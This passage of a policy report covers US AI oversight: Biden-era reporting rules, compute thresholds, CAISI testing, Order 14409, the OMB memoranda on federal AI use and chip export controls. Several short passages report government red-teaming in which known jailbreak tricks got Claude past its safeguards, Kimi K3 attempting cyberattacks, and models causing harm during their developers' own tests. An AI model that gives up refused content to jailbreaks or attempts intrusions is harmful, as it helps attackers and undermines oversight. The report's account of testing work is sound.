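| NIST guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models | Second draft in January 2025 |

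The comment period on the proposed quarterly reports closed on October 11, 2024, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. More than a year later, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* still listed only the proposal. So the mandatory reporting system that Biden announced in October 2023 produced one confidential survey.

### Did Biden stretch the Defense Production Act?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president ensure that the country produced what its military needed. Republican lawmakers and technology trade groups objected that Biden was using a wartime supply law to supervise a civilian industry. They argued that companies were developing chatbots for office workers and students, that chatbots were not in short supply, and that Congress had never voted to regulate them.

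Biden's lawyers had a good textual argument that the Defense Production Act authorized the reporting rules. The Act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security. The Commerce Department had used this power for years to survey industries. Biden also did not use the Act's most forceful powers, which let a president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders.

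In its September 2024 proposal, Commerce gave four reasons why the military's suppliers needed the information. The suppliers would have to build dual-use foundation models into their products to stay competitive. They needed the models to work reliably, because an error in a weapon could kill someone, and they needed models that an enemy could not disable or manipulate. They also had to prepare for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons.

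The first three reasons fit the statute well. An official who wants to know whether a fighter aircraft can depend on a model needs to see how the developer tested that model. The fourth fits less well, since almost any dangerous product could help an adversary, and a president could use the same reasoning to demand reports from much of the chemical or drug industry. Biden's purpose also counts against him, because he placed the reporting duty under the heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI" and presented the order to the public as protection from AI's risks in general.

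The January survey was probably lawful because it closely resembled the industry studies that the Act mentions. Quarterly reports with no end date would have been easier to challenge. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so Commerce would have had to persuade a court that its reading was the best one. No court ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order.

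The Act's penalties were also too weak for the job, a flaw its critics rarely mentioned. Someone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and prosecutors seldom jail executives over paperwork. Congress would have had to pass a new statute to set a penalty in proportion to the companies' size.

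### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between training compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a model trained today with just under 10^26 operations may be more capable than one trained two years ago with just over that number. They can also make a model much more capable without adding much training compute, by training a small model on the outputs of a large one or letting a finished model spend longer reasoning about each question.

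The same year, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, defended thresholds as a first filter. Training compute is easy to measure, a company knows it before training starts, and only rich companies can afford large amounts. A regulator can use it to decide which models to examine more closely, then test those models to judge how dangerous they are. Their argument doesn't depend on a model trained with 1.02 × 10^26 operations being dangerous and one trained with 0.96 × 10^26 being safe.

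This reply works well for false alarms, because a company with a harmless large model would have lost only a few hundred hours a year to paperwork. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, since the government would never hear of them. Biden's lower biological threshold partly fixed this, and it applied to real models. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, reported in 2024 that it had used about 10^24 operations to train its protein model ESM3, ten times the threshold. But Biden set no lower threshold for models that specialize in hacking.

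The thresholds also need regular updating. Biden told Commerce to keep them current, but the department kept 10^26 operations in its September 2024 proposal, and the order containing that instruction was later revoked. Nobody has shown that danger begins at that number. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 for the models it treats as a systemic risk, which Chun and colleagues describe as reportedly a compromise between lawmakers who wanted 10^24 and those who wanted 10^26. The tenfold difference between Europe and America mattered at the time because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, by outside estimates, which put it above the European threshold and well below Biden's.

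In September 2024 Commerce wrote that its threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI estimated that xAI used several times that amount to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. The number of models above the threshold today is uncertain, because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute and the federal government never built the register that would have counted them. The newest models of the largest American companies very probably exceed it. Meta alone planned to have, by the end of 2024, several times as many H100s as a company needs to train such a model in a month.

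### California and New York keep the threshold

State lawmakers copied Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations. Scott Wiener used it in California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

Wiener made two useful changes in SB 53. A developer has to count the computing it uses to refine a model after the first training run, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a university or small start-up that trained a model this large would have much less to do.

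Under Biden's approach, companies would have given the Commerce Department detailed information about their models, confidentially and in advance. California's SB 53 instead requires companies to publish their safety plans, but they do not have to tell the state about a training run before it starts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum under the Defense Production Act.

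The law also requires California's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model. This is slower than letting an agency change the threshold directly, as Biden intended, but a new governor cannot cancel the process alone.

### The AI Safety Institute and its agreements with developers

Company reports are of limited use to officials who cannot check them. Vice President Harris announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and Commerce placed it in NIST. The institute took on much of the work that section 4 gave to NIST, such as writing guidance on red-teaming and developing ways to measure dangerous abilities.

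The institute had no legal power to demand access to models, so it had to ask developers for it. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out weaknesses in both agreements. They did not require anyone to publish the test results, and other leading developers had not signed.

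The institute nevertheless published some results. It and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month, on subjects including biology and hacking. The American testers tried publicly known tricks for getting around Claude's safeguards, and in most cases the model then gave answers it should have refused to give. Li had asked for this kind of independent check, and a company would have little reason to publicize such a result itself.

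In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He dropped "safety" from the name but kept the testing, with more attention to national security and foreign models. The center's access to American models grew in May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their agreements, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The center had completed more than 40 assessments by then. SecureWorld wrote that every major American lab now took part, though Meta was not among these five companies.

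By one measure, Trump's administration had more access to unreleased models than Biden's, and got it without a reporting law. But the companies could still withdraw, and outsiders had to trust that the tests were good.

### Order 14409 and classified testing

On June 2, 2026, Trump shifted government testing from NIST toward the intelligence agencies. In Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he told several departments to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run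 critical infrastructure. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorize a licensing requirement.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training compute | Score on hacking tests |
| Who can tell | Anyone who knows the training compute | The NSA director |
| When the government learns of it | Before or during training | Once the model is ready to test |
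| Dangers covered | Weapons, hacking, loss of human control | Hacking |
| Developer's duty | Mandatory reports | Voluntary access |
| Public knowledge of the standard | Published threshold | Classified |

Trump's approach answers Hooker's objection because it covers a small model that is very good at hacking and excludes a large harmless one. But it loses the advance warning that Biden's rules gave, since officials cannot test a model that a company has only planned. That warning matters more after the incidents of 2026, when some models caused harm during their developers' own tests, before release. The new tests, as the order describes them, also omit evasion of human control, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition.

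The Congressional Research Service identifies other gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the NSA might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance. Orders like this work faster than a reporting rule, but companies have no published standard for predicting when officials will issue them.

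The administration finished the details of the tests by August 3, a White House official told Reuters, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their models' break-ins. The official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results, Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the White House's cyber office later declined to produce the key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

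Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help criminals. But neither reason justifies hiding the general rules, such as what kinds of ability make a model "covered" or how a company becomes a trusted partner.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their staff can already handle classified work, and the centers take no money from the developers whose models they would judge. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Using outside assessors would add time and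 cost, but it would let a second group of experts check the tests while keeping them secret.

### The center's work in late 2026

In June 2026 the administration reportedly also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports*). Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House that month to let the center resume publishing them. In August Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, asked the Commerce Department why the center had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

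The halt was partial or temporary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, states that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which came out in June and August, after the reported instruction. According to Khanna's letter, the center and its British counterpart also found that the guardrails of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

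The center can test an open Chinese model without asking its developer, because anyone can download the weights. Results that embarrass a Chinese company also cause the administration less trouble at home than results that embarrass an American one. If the center publishes only its results on Chinese models, Americans will learn more from their government about the dangers of those models than about the dangers of the American models most of them use.

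The center has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor, Chris Falls, left after a few months. The Associated Press wrote that Falls resigned, but Khanna cited reports that the White House forced him out too. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of what Britain gives its equivalent. It still does some work on dangers other than hacking. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the chemistry risks that models pose, which it developed with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI stands for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the center's third name. Under that name it has also advised developers on how to prepare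 for and respond to incidents during training and testing.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could be right. Without published results for American models, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone at the White House changed a finding.

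## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Without a new statute, Biden could require very little of AI companies, but he could tell federal agencies how to buy and use AI. Agencies use it to help make many decisions, including who qualifies for a benefit, which patients are at risk and which foreign travelers to admit. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress had told OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. It essentially repeated the order in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 because OMB had still not issued any, according to Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. OMB issued binding rules in March 2024. Trump's OMB replaced them a year later but kept most of their structure.

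### Li's testimony on procurement

On September 14, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Fei-Fei Li testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. In her written statement, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023), she argued that federal purchasing could shape responsible AI "in a more immediate and direct way than any future regulation" from Congress. A company that wants a federal contract has to accept the government's conditions, and may then sell the same improved product to other customers. Purchasing conditions work best on companies that need the contracts, such as a small firm that sells benefits software. A company with hundreds of millions of chatbot users could refuse them.

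Li wanted vendors to disclose how their systems worked, how they had designed, collected and labeled their data, what risks the systems posed, and how the government could evaluate them. She used credit scoring to show why the data matter. Research had found that loan approval tools were less accurate for low-income minority groups, whose credit histories contain less information. Buyers would miss this difference if they asked only for a tool's overall accuracy.

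Li also wanted government buyers to understand what vendors disclosed to them. Congress had already passed the AI Training Act for this purpose, and Li's institute had designed a course under it for the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. She was recommending training that her own employer provided, but the need was real because officials cannot use disclosures they don't understand.

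### Sections 7 and 10 of the order

Section 10 of Biden's order covered the government's own use of AI. It required OMB to have each agency appoint a chief AI officer, responsible for both promoting AI and managing its risks, and to have larger agencies set up boards of senior officials. OMB also had to write minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, based partly on the AI Bill of Rights and the NIST framework, and list the uses these practices would cover by default. Every year it had to tell agencies how to compile public inventories of their AI uses. Trump had first required these inventories in December 2020.

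Biden also wanted agencies to use more AI. He discouraged them from imposing blanket bans on generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. He told them to hire AI specialists faster, which addressed the shortage that Li and Rob Reich had complained about in June.

Section 7 of Biden's executive order covered discrimination by automated systems, including systems outside the federal government. The attorney general had a year to report on AI in criminal justice, including its use in bail, sentencing and crime forecasting. The health and agriculture departments had 180 days to address the automated systems that states use to run benefit programs, including how people could appeal decisions to a human. Other departments had to write guidance on software that screens tenants or job applicants.

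Most of these tasks were to write guidance, hold meetings or produce reports. They could help a landlord or employer understand how existing civil rights law applied to software, but they did not forbid anything new.

### OMB's memorandum M-24-10

OMB published a draft of its rules on November 1, 2023, and received 208 written comments (OMB, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use*, 2024). Shalanda Young, OMB's director, issued the final version on March 28, 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden's order had allowed. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-10, gave agencies until December 1, 2024, to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI in question.

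The practices applied when an AI system's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affected rights or safety. They also covered simple systems. Friedler and Selbst cite a Department of Veterans Affairs tool that estimates patients' health risks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than current AI.

Young's memorandum covered more agencies than Biden's order did because she relied on the two acts of Congress, which define "agency" to include independent regulators such as the FTC. Biden had only encouraged those regulators to act. But she did not require agencies to impose the practices on states, cities and other recipients of federal grants. A city police department could still use federal money to buy facial recognition software without testing it under these rules.

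Young adopted most of Li's list of disclosures, but much of it only as advice. Young wrote that agencies "should" obtain documents on what a system could do and where it failed, and should check contractors' claims themselves. But if a system affected rights or safety, the agency had to document where the data came from and whether they suited the task. If it could not get the data, it had to get an adequate description from the vendor. In September 2024 OMB also told agencies, in a memorandum on purchasing (M-24-18), to make sure the AI they bought met the minimum practices.

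Li's testimony probably had little to do with the timing of the draft rules. OMB had promised them in May 2023, and Friedler and Selbst point out that a 26-page draft released two days after the order must have been in progress well before it.

### How the rules would apply to a benefits system

Suppose a federal agency buys software that predicts which people on disability benefits no longer qualify, and caseworkers usually follow its recommendation to stop payments. The software is then a principal basis for the decision, so M-24-10 would have applied in full.

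The agency would first have had to write an impact assessment stating the expected benefit, such as fewer incorrect payments, and how it would measure it. It would also have had to describe the risks and assess the data. The data could easily be a problem. If the vendor trained the software on past decisions to stop payments, the software would have learned to imitate caseworkers, including their mistakes. Young told agencies not to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

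The agency next had to test the system under conditions as close as possible to real use. This applied even if the vendor refused to share its code, because the agency could submit test cases and examine the answers. Someone who had not helped develop the system then had to review the assessment and the test results.

Because this system affects rights, the agency also had to compare its performance across demographic groups. In a test of 20,000 people who all still qualify, half from one group and half from another, the software might wrongly recommend stopping payments to 200 people in the first group and 600 in the second. It would be right about 96% of the people tested, but its error rate would be 2% for the first group and 6% for the second. The agency would have had to find out why, for instance by checking whether the software was using postal codes as a stand-in for race, and to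 reduce any gap that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Young also required agencies to consult the communities affected, which might have revealed such problems sooner.

Once the system was in use, the agency had to explain it in plain language in its public inventory. If a woman lost her benefits because of the system, the agency would have notified her that it had used AI, told her how to contact the agency, and explained any right to appeal. Where practicable, a human would have reconsidered her case, and she could have opted out of the AI altogether. Young did not require an opt-out if the agency used the software solely to detect fraud.

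The agency had to keep monitoring the system and repeat the real-world tests at least once a year. If the risks became unacceptable and the agency could not reduce them enough, it had to stop using the system as soon as practicable.

These protections were weaker than they appeared. Young qualified many of them with phrases such as "where practicable", and neither the memorandum nor the order gave the woman a right to sue if the agency skipped the tests.

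### What Trump's OMB kept and dropped

Three days after returning to office, Trump told OMB to revise the memorandum. The replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (archived by AGORA, 2025), came out on April 3, 2025, and is about a third shorter. It merged Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one, "high-impact" AI, which covers largely the same systems.

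| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers and boards | Required | Required | Kept |
| Public inventory | Every year | Every year | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Show that AI suits the task better than alternatives | Compare AI with existing processes, analyze costs, and have an official sign to accept the risk | Changed |
| Testing before use | Required | Required, except for limited pilots | Mostly kept |
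| Independent review | Required | Required | Kept |
| Monitoring | Human review at least yearly | Periodic human review "where feasible" | Loosened |
| Discrimination | Look for gaps between groups and reduce harmful bias | Look for possible violations of civil rights law | Narrowed |
| Public consultation | Consult affected communities | Let people submit feedback where appropriate | Loosened |
| Notice that AI contributed to an adverse decision | Required | Not required | Dropped |
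| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate | Kept |
| Opting out of AI | Where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible | Mostly dropped |
| Duty to stop | Required | Required | Kept |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 | Postponed |

Friedler and Selbst find the continuity more striking than the changes. Friedler, a computer scientist, contributed to M-24-10 while working in Biden's White House, so she has a reason to see its influence in the replacement, but the two texts support her view. Trump's OMB even kept the requirement to stop using a system that does not comply. Friedler and Selbst explain that any large organization needs a document of this kind because officials cannot apply a principle as vague as "be fair," and a separate rule for each of thousands of systems would be unworkable.

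The signature required by M-25-21 is an improvement. A named person accepts the risk after seeing the independent reviewer's comments, so an inspector who investigates a failure knows whom to ask.

With the notice requirement dropped, the woman in the example would presumably still learn that her payments had stopped, but the agency would not have to tell her that software had recommended it. M-25-21 still gives her a chance to appeal, but she is less likely to challenge the software's error if she does not know software was involved.

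Trump's OMB also changed the rules on discrimination, removing the words "equity" and "bias" and asking agencies to look for violations of the law. In a separate order, Trump rejected the theory of disparate impact, under which a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. Friedler and Selbst say he misstated current law, but agencies work for him. An agency that found error rates of 2% and 6% could now argue that it had found no violation and had nothing to fix.

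OMB also removed education and election systems from its list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Software used to determine who gets student aid could still meet the general definition, which mentions access to education, but an agency would have to decide that itself.

### Evidence on compliance

Agencies struggled with the easiest requirement, listing their AI. Before M-24-10 came out, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found incomplete and inaccurate inventories. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO also criticized OMB because it had not yet written the guidance Congress had requested.

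Friedler and Selbst report that the 2024 inventories listed more than 2,000 uses of AI, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Under Biden's instructions, agencies also had to describe the risks of the more sensitive systems and how they were addressing those risks. But the agencies compiled these lists themselves, and GAO's findings are a reason not to rely too heavily on the total.

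M-24-10's deadline passed seven weeks before Trump took office, and OMB replaced the memorandum four months after the deadline. OMB gave agencies another year, until April 3, 2026, to put in place practices that Biden had wanted by the end of 2024.

Some agencies still were not ready for the AI risk management deadline. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security among those lagging. Its shorter account, *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*, reported that the Labor, State and Veterans Affairs departments, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency had met the requirements. Others had reclassified some of their systems or had work left to do, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

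The two lagging departments matter more than their number suggests because they do most of the work of identifying criminal suspects, matching faces and assessing the risk posed by people who want to enter the country. OMB lists all three as high-impact uses of AI, and a mistake in this work can lead to someone being detained.

### What binds agencies in late 2026

M-25-21 still governs how agencies use AI. A companion memorandum issued the same day, M-25-22, requires contracts for high-impact AI to comply with the minimum practices. Sections 7 and 10 of Biden's order lapsed when Trump revoked it. He also revoked the February 2023 order on racial equity.

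Some duties are required by statute and do not depend on either president. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases the inventories on the 2022 act as well as on M-25-21 and Trump's order of December 2020, which Biden never revoked. The 2020 act requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036. A future president could rewrite the minimum practices with another memorandum, but would need Congress to abolish the inventories or the plans.

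Trump's OMB has also used purchasing to influence AI models. Under a later memorandum, M-26-04, contracts for large language models must require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", according to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a guide by the software vendor Fiddler AI. An agency can cancel a company's contract if it doesn't comply. These terms are much tougher than M-24-10's advice to buyers. They support Li's argument that purchasing can set norms without a new law, but they also show that the norms can change with the president. A company may also have trouble knowing whether it has complied, because neutrality is harder to test than an error rate.

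According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, a more recent GAO report found that OMB's guidance did not fully address the privacy risks of AI. M-24-10 had the same weakness. Friedler and Selbst recall that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, which made new privacy rules hard to justify inside the government.

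Record-keeping could also limit appeals. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An output is more likely to count as one if an agency relies on it for a decision, as the caseworkers in the example did. But agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. If an agency put the software's recommendation in that category, a person reviewing the woman's appeal might have no record of it to check.

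### Did the rules slow useful projects?

Lynne Parker, a White House science official who had also worked on AI policy under Biden, said the 2025 memoranda would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", according to IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*. The complaint is reasonable in principle. Assessments, tests, reviews and consultations take staff time, and the delays they cause can hurt people. If a model can identify veterans at risk of suicide, delaying its use could leave some of them without help.

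But Biden's OMB had limited that burden. The practices did not apply to basic research or to most low-stakes tools, and an agency that could not meet the deadline could request an extension of up to one year. The 2,000 uses in the 2024 inventories show that agencies were not avoiding AI, though the total does not show how many projects they dropped or postponed.

Trump's revision is better evidence. His OMB kept the assessments, testing and independent review, which probably take up much of the time before a system can start. It dropped the notice to people affected, which adds little work for an agency that already writes to them about its decisions. It also dropped the opt-out, which is more of a burden because an agency has to pay staff to handle cases without the software. The new exemption for pilots answers the complaint directly by letting an agency try a system on a small scale first.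 OMB requires a pilot to be "of limited scale and duration" but sets no maximum for either, so a chief AI officer could let one run for a long time.

Another argument for safeguards is that they encourage adoption. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers risk assessments, public inventories and ways to appeal especially important for building trust in the government's use of AI. This argument applies the case for responsible leadership to government offices. It is plausible for services that people can choose whether to use, but someone who depends on disability benefits has to deal with the agency whether or not she trusts its software.

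### Waivers, reclassification and national security

Under both memoranda, a chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice if following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is broad, and the official who decides is also responsible for promoting AI. But the officer has to give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. The National Archives has set itself a stricter standard, allowing waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", National Law Review reports.

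Reclassifying a system is easier than getting a waiver. Once an agency decides that a system is not high-impact, the practices no longer apply, so it does not need a waiver. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could remove a listed use from the rules, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can make that decision by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency has to send OMB the decision itself only on request. Both memoranda require the agency to publish a summary of each decision and the reasons for it, where law and policy allow. The agencies that reclassified systems around the April deadline may have been correcting honest mistakes, but they also had an obvious incentive to avoid the practices.

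Hiring shows that the high-impact category is open to interpretation. OMB lists the screening of applicants for federal jobs as a high-impact use when AI is a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the category. That advice is defensible if a manager reads every application and uses the software only as a second opinion. But if the software ranks 500 applicants and the manager reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 480.

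The national security exemptions are wider. Neither memorandum covers AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department does not have to list its AI uses individually, though its ordinary office systems are subject to the practices. Biden planned to fill this gap with a separate national security memorandum that would include safeguards for uses that could affect Americans' rights. In June 2026 Trump issued a memo that pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

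Intelligence agencies cannot publish their methods, so some exemption is necessary. But they can still test a system for errors and have an independent colleague with the right clearance review it. OMB could have required those practices and exempted the agencies only from the public ones. People wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's software are among the least likely to find out, so they depend more than most on checks inside the agency.

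## Chip export controls, foreign talent and international agreements

Biden also pursued American leadership abroad. He kept the best AI chips and some American investment out of China, tried to bring more AI researchers to the United States, and asked other governments to adopt common safety principles. He promised in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) to promote those principles "with other nations, including our competitors". China was the main competitor, the main target of the chip controls, and the largest foreign source of researchers for American AI, so the three policies often conflicted.

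### The chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, three days after the White House published the AI Bill of Rights, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring companies to get a license before selling advanced AI chips to China. Officials would refuse applications by default, so the requirement was effectively a ban. It also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision, the controls would have achieved little, because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has its chips made in Taiwan.

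The bureau used two measures. The first was processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800. The second was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which have to share results constantly and are idle when slow links delay them.

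A chip needed a license only if it reached both thresholds. The A100 did, with a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia therefore built the A800, which had the same processing performance but a link speed of 400, and sold it to China legally. It did the same with the newer H100, selling the H800 in China. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that the 2022 rules made large deployments harder but "never limited the performance of processors sold to Chinese companies".

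### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It removed link speed from the test and added a "performance density threshold", according to its announcement. Density is a chip's processing performance divided by its area in square millimeters. A data center chip now needed a license if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, according to Mondaq. The A800, which had been legal, still scored 4,992 and was now banned.

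The density test addressed a different workaround, which the bureau described as "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" to get the same computing power, according to Export Compliance Daily. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needed a license even though it was less than half as powerful as an A100. A chip with the same performance and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 5, so its maker could usually sell it to China after notifying the government.

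| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Sale to China under the 2022 rule | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Barred | Barred |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Barred |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Barred | Barred |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Barred |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The new test covered many more products, including powerful gaming chips, and "not just those chips needed to train frontier AI models", as CSET explains. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the rules, the H20. It had about a seventh of the H100's processing performance, which made it poor for training, but it had fast memory and was good at running finished models.

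### The August 2023 order on investment

Biden also restricted investment. On August 9, 2023, he signed Executive Order 14105, which told the Treasury Department to control American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology and certain kinds of AI. China has plenty of its own money, so he was more concerned about the help that tends to come with American investment, such as managerial advice, introductions to customers and help with recruiting.

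Treasury's final rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It forbade Americans to invest in a Chinese company developing an AI system for military use or mass surveillance, or any system trained with more than 10^25 operations. Investors had to notify Treasury of deals involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations. Biden required American developers to report a general model only above 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold at which Treasury banned investment in a Chinese one.

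The investment controls were much more durable than Order 14110, the October order on AI safety. Trump left them in place, and in December 2025 Congress wrote them into the annual defense bill, extended them to more countries and technologies, and told Treasury to write new rules. Congress never gave as much support to any of the order's safety measures.

### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later. Both came close to the best American models and were free to download. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s in under two months. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of Biden's reporting threshold.

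DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that the 2022 rule allowed. Opponents of chip controls cite DeepSeek as proof that the policy failed, but V3 is better evidence that the first rule had a gap than that such controls cannot work. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write special software to make up for the H800's slower links. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of an American policy, said in a 2024 interview that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

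Chinese companies also got chips illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

By late 2026 the strongest open models came from China, though they trailed the best closed American models by some months. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies using Chinese models, and had warned that replacing the models later would take years. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing was meanwhile courting other countries with its open models.

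A seven-month lag may mean that the controls have kept China from fully catching up, or that Chinese developers are following American discoveries at the usual speed for followers. These developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which chip controls do not prevent. Nobody can observe how China would have done with unlimited chips, so an exact estimate of the controls' effect is impossible.

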